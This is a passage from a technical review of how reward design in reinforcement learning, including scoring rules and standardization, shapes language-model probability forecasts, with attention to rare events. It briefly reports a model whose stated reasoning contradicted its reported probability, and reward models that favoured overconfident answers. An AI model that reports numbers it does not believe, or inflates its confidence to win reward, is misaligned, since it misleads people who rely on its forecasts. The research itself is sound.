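Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They trained it with the quadratic and the logarithmic reward, each with and without standardization, and sampled 16 responses per group. The test set had 230 events, most with more than two possible outcomes. The model forecast each event on several dates, making 3,188 forecasts per run. The table gives the results after 39 training steps. The quadratic penalty here adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from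 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Reward | Standardized | Quadratic penalty | Average logarithmic score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Quadratic | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

In the main evaluation, the untrained model had a quadratic penalty of 0.731, and giving every option the same probability resulted in a penalty of 0.771. Training with standardization therefore made the model worse, and with the logarithmic reward the trained model did slightly worse than equal probabilities.

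Invalid forecasts received the worst possible score, which could explain about half of the gap in the quadratic penalty between the two runs with the quadratic reward. They cannot explain the gap between the two runs with the logarithmic reward, because those runs had similar numbers of invalid forecasts. Among forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair, standardization still made the scores significantly worse. How often the model's top choice was right did not differ significantly. Standardization mostly harmed calibration, because the standardized models put too much probability on their favored outcomes.

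### Standardization compared with the choice of rule

In the same table, standardizing the reward changed the results more than the choice of scoring rule did. Without standardization, switching from the quadratic to the logarithmic reward changed the quadratic penalty by 0.014 and the logarithmic score by 0.027. Adding standardization to the logarithmic reward changed the quadratic penalty by 0.092, more than six times as much, and the logarithmic score by 0.585, more than twenty times as much. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so the small differences between the rules may be partly due to chance.

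Calibration errors show a similar pattern, though they come from different tasks. Turtel and colleagues trained five models with different proper rules, all without standardization, and the models' errors ranged from 0.043 to 0.095. In the experiments by Bereket and Leskovec, standardization alone raised the error by 0.237 and 0.256.

None of these experiments measured reports below 1%, where standardization should in theory do the most harm in relative terms. Standardization also removes much of what distinguishes the rules, because the division brings the rewards for each question's responses to about the same scale, however much influence the rule would have given that question. An experiment that compared scoring rules while standardization was on would therefore reveal little about the rules themselves.

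Without standardization, the choice of scoring rule matters again, and a common penalty can make it decisive. Many developers subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. Turtel and colleagues leave it out because it trades forecast quality against closeness to the original model. The model that maximizes the penalized reward gives each report with probability proportional to the original model's probability times exp(expected reward/β).

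Bereket and Leskovec used β = 0.001 in the gene experiment. Suppose the evidence warrants a 1% probability for the leaking dam, but the original model reports 0.1% and 1% equally often. With that β and no standardization, the best trained model would report 1% only 1.08 times as often as 0.1% under the quadratic rule, 1.04 times as often under the spherical rule, and more than a million times as often under the logarithmic rule. Multiplying the quadratic reward by about 170, which has the same effect as dividing β by 170, would produce the same preference as the logarithmic rule.

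## Training experiments on forecasts of real events

Turtel and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the choice of scoring rule matters in practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same questions with the same settings, changing only the reward. All five rewards favor truthful reports, so ideal training would have produced the same forecasts each time. But after a short training run, the five models differed, mostly by small amounts.

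### Five rewards, one model

The researchers used the 7,076 news questions described earlier, left out standardization and clipped reports at 0.1% and 99.9%. Each run took 200 steps with 32 questions per step, for a total of 6,400 questions, slightly less than one pass through the data. Besides the three standard rules, they used Beta(2,8), which emphasizes probabilities around 10% or 20%, and Beta(8,8), which puts nearly all its weight near 50%.

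They tested each model on 965 other questions, of which 28.5% resolved as "yes". Each model forecast every question five times, and the table covers all 4,825 forecasts per model. Ranking ability is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, so random guessing scores 0.5. Length is the average number of tokens, or word fragments, in a response.

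| Reward | Quadratic penalty (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Calibration error (ECE) | Ranking ability | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Quadratic | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
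| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five trained models had a significantly lower quadratic penalty than the untrained one. The models trained with the three standard rules had penalties within 0.003 of one another, and all were at least 0.018 below the untrained model's. For comparison, a forecaster who answered 28.5% to every question would have a penalty of 0.204.

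The rewards had a larger effect on response length. The Beta(8,8) model's responses were seven times as long as the spherical model's, so the runs used different amounts of computing power. Despite its longer responses, the Beta(8,8) model had the worst accuracy scores of the five.

Only the logarithmic and quadratic models scored best of the five under the rules they were trained with. Under their own rules, the spherical and Beta(2,8) models lost to models trained with other rules, and the Beta(8,8) model came last. If each model had learned what its own reward emphasizes, all five should have scored best under their own rules.

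The ranking also depends on whether the models are scored on one forecast per question or on the median of five. With one forecast, the Beta(2,8) model had the best quadratic and logarithmic scores. With the median, the quadratic model came first under all five rules. These differences are too fragile to show that one of the standard rules trains a more accurate forecaster.

### Bias, information and noise

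Two models can have the same quadratic penalty for different reasons. To separate them, Turtel and colleagues used a method that two of them, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, had helped to develop in 2021. It assumes that each forecast reflects a hidden, normally distributed signal, and it estimates three properties of the forecasts:

- **Bias** is a consistent tendency to report too much or too little, such as adding two points to the risk of every dam.
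- **Information** is variation that tracks what happens, such as higher reports for the dams that go on to fail.
- **Noise** is variation unrelated to what happens, such as reporting 1% for a dam in one response and 10% in the next.

The table shows how much each property contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated penalty. A negative number means the property got worse.

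| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Quadratic | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

Lower bias accounts for more than half of the gain under every rule. After training, all five models gave low probabilities much more often, so the untrained model probably overestimated how likely these events were. This correction may not help with dams, because only 27% of the training events happened, and a model can learn from that to lower its forecasts without learning whether a leaking dam warrants 0.1% or 1%.

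The logarithmic and quadratic models reached almost the same total, the logarithmic model by becoming more consistent and the quadratic model by becoming better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The researchers point out that noise matters less to someone who can combine several forecasts. Taking the median of five forecasts raised the quadratic model's ranking ability from 0.751 to 0.771 and the logarithmic model's from 0.741 to 0.752.

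### Repeating two of the runs

Training involves chance, for example in which responses the model produces, so the researchers ran the logarithmic and quadratic conditions with three random seeds each. The table gives the mean of the three runs, with the range in brackets.

| | Logarithmic reward | Quadratic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | 0.1651 (0.1638 to 0.1670) | 0.1662 (0.1635 to 0.1682) |
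| Logarithmic score | −0.5126 (−0.5184 to −0.5096) | −0.5242 (−0.5268 to −0.5195) |
| Calibration error | 0.043 (0.031 to 0.063) | 0.066 (0.059 to 0.073) |
| Ranking ability | 0.7395 (0.7354 to 0.7431) | 0.7395 (0.7331 to 0.7521) |

The quadratic reward lost its small lead on the quadratic penalty and its lead in ranking ability. The logarithmic reward still had the lower average calibration error, but its worst run was less well calibrated than the best quadratic run. If the reward made no difference, the logarithmic runs would still do this well or better on calibration about one time in ten.

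The two rewards differ more clearly on the logarithmic score, where every run trained with the logarithmic reward beat every run trained with the quadratic one. Chance alone would produce that result one time in twenty. The difference in the averages could come from just 24 of the 4,825 forecasts, if those 24 events happened and the quadratic model had given them 0.1% while the logarithmic model had given them 1%.

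The quadratic runs again had more information, and the logarithmic runs again had less bias and noise. The estimated probability of each difference was above 99.9%, but these estimates come from a statistical model fitted to only three runs per reward, so they may overstate how likely a fourth run would be to show the same differences. The differences are consistent with the equal ranking ability under the two rewards, since extra noise in individual forecasts can cancel the benefit of extra information.

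The spherical, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) results each rest on one run. The researchers also note that they used one base model, one set of questions and one group of training settings, which they did not tune separately for each reward. They do not conclude that any rule is best in general.

Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which built the questions with its own software. The company's page *Our research* lists the paper as part of the work behind the models it supplies to businesses. The company therefore has an interest in showing that this kind of training works, but no obvious interest in which scoring rule performs best.

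### Reading the results for rare events

The events in this experiment were not rare. Their rate was about 570 times the annual failure rate of an average dam, and the reported results don't show forecasts near 1% or 0.1% separately.

The calibration error is especially uninformative about rare events. It groups forecasts into ten bins of equal width, so reports of 0.1%, 1% and 9% all fall into the lowest bin, where overstatements and understatements can cancel. Suppose a tenth of the questions were about dams and warranted a forecast of 1%, but a model reported 0.1% for each. This tenfold error would add at most 0.0009 to the calibration error. The average gap in calibration error between the logarithmic and quadratic runs was 25 times as large, so it must come mainly from errors elsewhere on the probability scale or from much larger errors near its ends.

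The paper's calibration plots use the same wide bins. According to the paper, the trained models generally follow the line of perfect calibration more closely than the untrained model and use low probabilities much more often, but it gives no figures for the lowest bin. The clip also removes the part of the logarithmic rule that differs most from the other rules.

The logarithmic score offers some indirect evidence because it is the measure most sensitive to confident mistakes. Four of the five rules weight the two ends of the probability scale equally, but they differ greatly in the share of their weight that lies below 10%. The table compares that share with the trained model's logarithmic score for each of the three ways of counting forecasts.

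| Reward | Weight below 10% | Score, all forecasts | Score, one per question | Score, median of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, clipped | 34% | −0.513 | −0.517 | −0.505 |
| Quadratic | 10% | −0.519 | −0.516 | −0.503 |
| Spherical | 6% | −0.527 | −0.519 | −0.518 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.003% | −0.554 | −0.561 | −0.538 |

Over all forecasts, models scored worse the less weight their training rule put near probabilities of 0 and 1. The logarithmic and quadratic models swapped places on the other two measures, but the spherical model stayed third and the Beta(8,8) model last. The Beta(8,8) model's quadratic penalty was 7% lower than the untrained model's, but its logarithmic score improved by only 1%, probably because it made confident mistakes that its reward barely penalized.

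This is what the weight function predicts, and it suggests that a reward that ignores the ends of the scale leaves errors there. The evidence is tentative because two of the four rules had only one run each. It also concerns events that a model wrongly called very unlikely, so it doesn't show whether a model can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

### The logarithmic reward in other experiments

Some other experiments used only the logarithmic reward, so they show results under that rule but cannot compare it with others. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions with the logarithmic reward, the same clip and no standardization. Its calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.060 on 500 later questions, and from 0.218 to 0.104 on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.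 Before training, its logarithmic scores on both sets were about −0.72, worse than the −0.69 for answering 50% every time. After training, they were −0.60 on the first set and −0.57 on the second.

Of these experiments, the one closest to rare events is about sudden disruptions to trade. For *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with the logarithmic reward to predict whether an index of supply problems for a country or product would jump in the next month. A jump counted if it exceeded one standard deviation of the index's past monthly changes. Jumps this large occurred in 14.9% of the training questions and 10.4% of the 452 test questions.

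| Forecaster | Quadratic penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 0.143 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained | 0.079 | 0.053 |
| Always 14.9% | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Always zero | 0.104 | 0.104 |

The last row and the 0.045 above it follow from the published shock rates. Training clearly helped, because the untrained model did worse than a forecaster who ruled out every shock. But the trained model's calibration error was slightly higher than that of a forecaster who always predicted the training average. An error of five percentage points is also large for an event that happens only 10% of the time.

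The share of responses that explicitly started from a base rate rose from 9% to 50%. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewards based only on outcomes may, in some setups, lead models to fall back on base rates, which would be hedging if the evidence supported a more definite forecast. Here the model did more than repeat the average. Of the 10% of questions it rated most likely, 35% were followed by a shock, compared with 13% before training.

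In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic reports training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions, again without standardization. Mantic found training more stable with the quadratic reward than with the logarithmic one, and suggests this may be because the quadratic reward is bounded.

A small calculation supports the suggestion. Suppose four responses give an event probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 10%, and it happens. Under the logarithmic rule, the 10% response has an advantage of 2.3. With responses of 40%, 50%, 50% and 60%, the 60% response would have an advantage of only 0.19. The surprising outcome therefore pushes the model 12 times as hard as the ordinary one, compared with 1.4 times under the quadratic rule. Training with the logarithmic rule has to remain stable through occasional, very large updates when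 rare events happen.

Mantic also changed its model's output to a probability distribution for when the event will next occur. A program uses this distribution to calculate the chance that the event occurs before the deadline. Responses to the same question then almost never give exactly the same probability. This avoids groups of identical answers, which teach the model nothing. The format could also produce a probability such as 0.05% for a dam failure without the model writing those digits.

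### Drift toward 0% and 100%

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* gives the clearest report of extreme forecasts. It trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, using the quadratic reward throughout. With standardized GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without that division, the share was 7.9%.

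One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in an appearance with French President Emmanuel Macron. In its reasoning, the standardized model called the probability "extremely low, almost zero", but it then reported 0.000, which is more extreme. If the reasoning reflected what the model believed, this was a failure of honesty as well as calibration.

Standardization can explain the difference between 39.3% and 7.9%, but the scoring rule cannot, because both runs used the same one. Ye and colleagues found that standardization made forecasts too extreme under both the quadratic and the logarithmic reward.

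A smaller share of extreme forecasts is not always an improvement. If many of the questions had nearly certain answers, a model that made only 7.9% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90% would be hedging. After a later run on about 100,000 more questions, with penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, 13.1% of forecasts fell in those ranges, and many that had been close to zero were higher.

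Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead blame the length of training. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, they warn that training on outcomes can push forecasts toward 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data, and they suggest stopping early. They cite the Polymarket experiment, but the models in that experiment saw each question only once, so repeated passes did not cause the drift there.

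Training on the same questions more than once could still cause a similar problem. A model that has memorized how a question resolved gets the highest reward by reporting 0% or 100%, whatever the scoring rule, and it might then give extreme forecasts on new questions too. The Polymarket researchers avoided second passes through the data because these passes led to severe overfitting.

A second pass through the training questions does not always ruin a model, however. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published recipe with a quadratic reward, goes through 1,024 questions twice. Its reported score is one minus the quadratic penalty, so higher is better. On later questions, Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 0.800 to 0.826 in the first pass, dipped to 0.807 during the second and ended at 0.829. GLM-5.3's score rose from 0.795 to 0.841 and then 0.848, also with dips. These averages rule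 out a general collapse, but a drift from 1% to zero on a few unlikely events would barely change them.

Standardization is therefore the most likely cause of the drift. Longer training probably makes the drift worse, because the standardized target keeps moving away as the reported probabilities approach it. The choice among the standard scoring rules appears to matter less, although the Beta(8,8) result suggests that a rule with almost no weight near 0 and 1 can also leave extreme errors uncorrected.

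Sampling many responses may make the problem worse. In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, ivy0 reports that large groups of responses always contain a forecast of 0% and one of 100%, and calls this a big problem for smaller models. One of those two always gets the highest reward in the group, and for a rare event it is nearly always the forecast of 0%. Without standardization, the few cases where the event happens offset this on average, but a short training run may contain no such cases.

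### A forecaster that settled at 50%

Training can also end in complete hedging, with models answering 50% to every question. This happened consistently in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), an Oxford thesis in which Levy trained small models on questions that had already resolved and let them consult old versions of Wikipedia articles.

Levy blames the noise in single outcomes, and a simpler experiment in the thesis shows how serious that noise can be. Levy took school math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability, so an answer of 30 meant a 30% chance. A small model got about 75% of the answers right when it was rewarded for closeness to the number itself. It averaged about 65% when the reward compared its answer with one random outcome drawn with that probability, which was no better than a model rewarded only for using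 the right format.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping standardization and says it weakens these results. But standardization does not obviously explain why the models answered 50%, because it normally pushes closely grouped forecasts away from the middle. Once all the responses in each group agreed, the models had little chance of moving away from 50%, whatever first led them to that answer.

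Levy had more success training on Polymarket prices instead of outcomes, which gave the model a probability to aim for rather than a yes or no. This removes most of the noise, and for rare events it would remove the long wait for the event to happen. But after further experiments, ivy0 found that the model's forecasting skill transferred poorly to other kinds of questions. The suspected reason is that heavily traded questions attract a lot of commentary, so the model learns to look up someone else's forecast. An engineer asking about a particular dam would seldom find one.

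## How existing models state small probabilities, and how to test them

Anyone can ask existing models about unlikely events and study the answers, whereas few people can train a large model three times with a different reward each time. Researchers have studied the phrases, numbers and forecasts that existing models produce, but rarely for probabilities below 5%.

### Phrases and round numbers

A model asked whether a sound dam will fail may answer "very unlikely" instead of giving a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested what 19 models mean by such phrases. Each model gave a whole number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven phrases, ten times. The paper compared these numbers with those people had given in 20 earlier studies. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".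 But most models gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do, so a reader may take either word to mean a smaller risk than the number the model assigns to it.

The researchers also tested how well models convert numbers to phrases and back. They gave a model a random number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stands for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, the best model, and 27.7 points for Llama 3 8B, the worst. Llama's average error was larger than the 25 points that would result from answering 50 every time.

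These averages cover the whole scale, with no separate figure for the low end. The researchers drew 30 starting numbers per model, of which only about two would be expected to be 5 or lower. Because the scale uses whole numbers, it also has no values between 0 and 1%, where most dams' yearly failure probabilities fall. Even GPT-5.5's average error is 90 times the yearly failure rate of an average dam.

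In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models describe simulated predictions, including flood forecasts, with one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their choices often did not follow the order of the probabilities. The lowest probability in the study was 5%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "exceptionally unlikely" for probabilities below 1%. A model that followed the panel's scale would therefore have had little reason to use that phrase, and the study's calibration measure would have penalized it for leaving a phrase unused.

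When models state their confidence as a number, they use only a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how confident they were in their answers to knowledge and math questions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. The most common was 90, 95 or 100, depending on the model, so the study does not show the lowest number that models habitually give to a rare event. On a scale from 0 to 20, the reports better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the smallest value above zero on that scale corresponds to 5%, which is too coarse for rare events such as dam failures.

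Even a reported 5% may be only approximate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people treat multiples of five as approximations, and models may have learned the same convention from human text. Some prompts don't let a model state a specific small probability. One in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten confidence classes, and the lowest covers 0 to 10%.

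A model that reports probabilities coarsely may still make finer distinctions. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) found that the probabilities models assign to strings of words separate impossible events from inconceivable ones, while people rate both near zero. However, these are probabilities of the wording rather than of the events it describes.

### Forecasts of real events

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models hedge toward 50%. They may give 60% to an event that warrants 85%, and they often give 95% when the outcome is already certain. If they hedged the same way at the low end, they would give 5% to events that are practically impossible. Alur and colleagues suspect that the hedging comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, but they do not test this.

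Platt scaling corrects the forecasts, here by multiplying their log-odds by a constant greater than one. With a constant of √3, a forecast of 5% becomes 0.6% and one of 1% becomes 0.035%. This improves accuracy only if the forecasts were too cautious. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same constant to the average forecasts of another system, and the quadratic penalty rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

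The direction of the error varies with the model and the prompt. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70% and overconfident above that. Two Claude Sonnet models given a narrative prompt assigned a 50% probability to events that happened 80% of the time.

Averages over whole test sets reveal little about rare events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket. On recent events, Claude Opus 4.1 had a quadratic penalty of 0.183, compared with 0.216 for a forecaster who always gave the average rate. A model could achieve that improvement without being able to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Similarly, every model in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) was better calibrated than market prices over 1,367 events, yet even the top-ranked model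 lost money betting against those prices.

An average can reverse the ranking of models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) scored forecasts of epidemics. More capable models did better at the single threshold that evaluators normally use, but worse when the scoring included the upper tail of the same forecasts. The more capable models had raised their estimates of how bad an outbreak could get, which improved their scores in the few places where the outbreak grew that large and worsened them in the many where it did not.

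### Overconfidence after preference training

Preference training appears to make models overstate their confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a likely cause in the reward models that stand in for human raters during RLHF. These gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high benchmark scores encourage models to guess.

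*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions by giving a percentage confidence in each option separately. Three of the four options were always wrong, so most of these percentages should have been low. Giving 25% to every option would have produced a calibration error of zero. The actual error averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in their usual chat format.

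That comparison covers all post-training together. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tests three methods separately by training Qwen3-4B with each on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, made calibration worse. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the log probability of the correct answer, so it effectively applies the logarithmic scoring rule to the model's internal probabilities.

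Models can greatly overstate their chance of success when success is uncommon. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model picked mathematical conjectures and estimated its chance of solving each one. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved 9 of 87, or about 10%.

These results do not show whether a model would understate or overstate the probability that a dam will fail. If the model predicts that the dam will hold, overconfidence makes its stated failure probability too low, while hedging toward 50% makes it too high.

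Developers rarely publish the rewards behind commercial models, so researchers can't trace these habits to a scoring rule. Different causes could also produce the same reports. If a model never reports less than 1%, it may have learned round numbers from human text, raters may have preferred cautious answers, a logarithmic reward may have penalized reports near zero, or the prompt may have asked for a whole percentage.

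### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the evidence warrants a 0.1% risk and a model reports zero. The expected quadratic penalty rises by 0.001², or one millionth. In the study by Li and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.1's penalty extended 0.01 on either side, ten thousand times that increase, so the error would be too small to detect even if the model made it on every question. The logarithmic score would not change either if the evaluator clipped reports at 0.1%, because a report of zero would be scored as 0.1%.

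Many tests of rare events would contain no events. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Estimating the rate takes far more data, because getting the standard error down to about 10% of the rate requires about 100 events, or about 100/p cases.

| Risk | Cases for a 95% chance of at least one event | Cases for 100 expected events |
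|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000,000 |

At the average failure rate of 0.05% a year, it would take almost 17 years to have a 95% chance of at least one failure among the Bureau of Reclamation's 360 higher-hazard structures, and more than 500 years to expect 100 failures. In practice, collecting the same amount of evidence would take longer because dams do not fail independently. One flood can destroy several, so a thousand dams in one river basin provide much less evidence than a thousand scattered ones. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that evaluating rare events can require large samples even when suitable scores are available.

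### Ranking earthquake forecasts

Seismologists have faced this problem for longer than AI developers. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) calculated how often a score would rank the better of two forecasts higher. One forecast gave each of 10,000 map cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gave each cell a third of that. They chose 0.1% because it was close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. They counted a forecast as ranked higher only if the confidence interval for the difference between the two forecasts' scores excluded zero.

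| True risk | Score | Prefers the true forecast | No preference | Prefers the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Quadratic | 20.8% | 79.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Logarithmic | 30.3% | 69.6% | 0.05% |
| 0.033% | Quadratic | 15.5% | 84.5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.033% | Logarithmic | 15.5% | 84.5% | under 0.01% |

Even with 10,000 cells and a threefold difference between the forecasts, the results are usually inconclusive under both scores. The logarithmic score does better when the higher forecast is true, but it doesn't extract more information from the data, since both scores depend only on the number of earthquakes. The higher forecast starts to score better at about 6.1 earthquakes under the logarithmic score and 6.7 under the quadratic. Once the confidence interval is taken into account, selecting the higher forecast takes at least 12 earthquakes with the logarithmic score and 13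 with the quadratic, so the logarithmic score's whole advantage in the table comes from the cases with exactly 12.

The choice of score matters more when both forecasts are wrong. On a realistic map of Italy with 8,993 cells, a forecast a thousand times too low scored better than one four times too high under the quadratic score, but worse under the logarithmic score. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be the right choice for alarm systems, where an overconfident forecast could endanger lives.

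An improper score can do much worse than either. Earthquake forecasting contests had used a gambling score that rewards each forecast relative to the others. When the researchers used it to compare both forecasts with a reference that was five times too high, the forecast that was too low scored higher than the true one 33% of the time, and the true one almost never scored higher.

### Scores and bins for tiny probabilities

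The loss that Parulekar and Liu designed for tiny probabilities treats errors by the same factor alike at every scale. With their weight 1/(q + ε)^k, the loss from misstating a risk by a given factor is roughly proportional to p^(2−k). They cancel this by multiplying each question's loss by p^(k−2) before averaging. With k = 2 and ε close to zero, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A tenfold understatement then loses 6.7 and a tenfold overstatement loses 1.4, whether the risk is 1% or one in a billion. The calculation requires the true probability p, so it works for events that researchers generate themselves but not for the failure of a real dam.

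Calibration plots also need finer bins near zero. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) starts with 101 narrow bins and merges them into groups with roughly equal numbers of forecasts, none wider than ten percentage points. This shows more detail where most forecasts lie, but the lowest bin still combines all forecasts below 0.5%. Bins spaced by factors of ten, such as 0.01% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 1%, would separate them.

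### A test that would separate the rules

An experiment with generated events could avoid most of these problems, because the experimenters would know every risk exactly. The lowest possible report in Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic experiment was 1%, but a new test could use invented dam inspection records with risks of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, mixed with questions whose correct probabilities are near 50%. The questions near 50% are necessary because the scoring rules differ mainly in how much weight they give rare events relative to common ones.

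Half of the records would contain the failure rates needed to calculate the risk, so missing knowledge could not explain a wrong report about those records. For the other half, the model would have to learn the rates during training.

The experimenters would train the same starting model on the same questions with the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rewards. They would turn standardization off, leave out the penalty for moving away from the original model, and cap response length so that each run had the same budget. The logarithmic reward would need a floor, such as one in a million, that is far below the smallest risk. With five random seeds per rule, all five runs under one rule would beat all five under another by chance once in 252 times, compared with once in 20 for three seeds.

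The starting model also has to state small probabilities. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. They proved that a reward's effect on any stated value is proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model reports 0.01% once in a thousand responses, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses would include it.

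Their remedy is supervised fine-tuning with equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. The dam test could include the same step, using reports of every size from 10% to 0.001%. The examples should pair records with random reports, because otherwise the fine-tuning would teach the model the risks in advance.

Luck would still be a problem if the reward depended on random outcomes. In a run of 6,400 questions, split equally among the four risks and the ordinary questions, there would be an 88% chance of seeing no failures among the 0.01% cases. Since the experimenters know the true risk, they can instead give each report its expected reward, which removes the luck without changing which report is best. Separate runs with random outcomes would show how much the luck matters.

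For each level of risk, the main results would be the typical ratio of the reported risk to the true risk and the share of reports that are exactly zero. In a plot of reported log-odds against true log-odds, hedging would appear as a slope below one, which means that the model pulls its reports toward a common value. On the records that allow a calculation, the experimenters could also compare the final report with the number in the model's reasoning, because a model that calculates 0.1% and reports 1% has a problem with honesty rather than knowledge.

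Another test is whether a model's probabilities for combined events are consistent with those for the individual events. If two independent dams each have a 1% risk of failure, the risk that both fail is 0.01% and the risk that at least one fails is 1.99%. A model that never reports less than 1% will overstate the first figure. Its reports are also inconsistent if it assigns 1% to each of ten separate ways a dam could fail and 1% to failure overall.

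*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* uses checks of this kind on real forecasts, including whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one. For rare events, the comparison should use ratios. If the ten ways to fail each get 0.1% and failure overall also gets 0.1%, the sum and the overall estimate differ by a factor of ten, but the squared difference is only 0.00008. These checks do not require outcomes or access to training, so they would also work on commercial models.

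### What theory predicts for each rule

If training corrects only errors with large misreporting losses, we can use those losses to predict which errors will remain. Suppose training corrects any error that loses at least as much as reporting 50% when the evidence warrants 52%. The table shows the smallest risk at which training with each rule would still correct a tenfold error.

| Rule | Tenfold understatement | Tenfold overstatement |
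|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.06% | 0.012% |
| Quadratic | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| Spherical | 3.7% | 0.36% |

The model trained with the logarithmic rule should distinguish risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, but may fail at 0.01%. The quadratic model should learn not to report 10% for a 1% risk, but it may still report 0.1% or zero. Its reports for risks of 0.1% and 0.01% should depend mostly on how it reported them before training. The spherical model should behave almost the same way, with slightly larger errors, and five seeds might not be enough to tell the two apart. More precise training would increase the logarithmic rule's advantage. If training corrected errors half as large in the middle of the scale, the smallest risks the models could distinguish would fall by half under the quadratic and spherical rules and to a quarter under the logarithmic rule.

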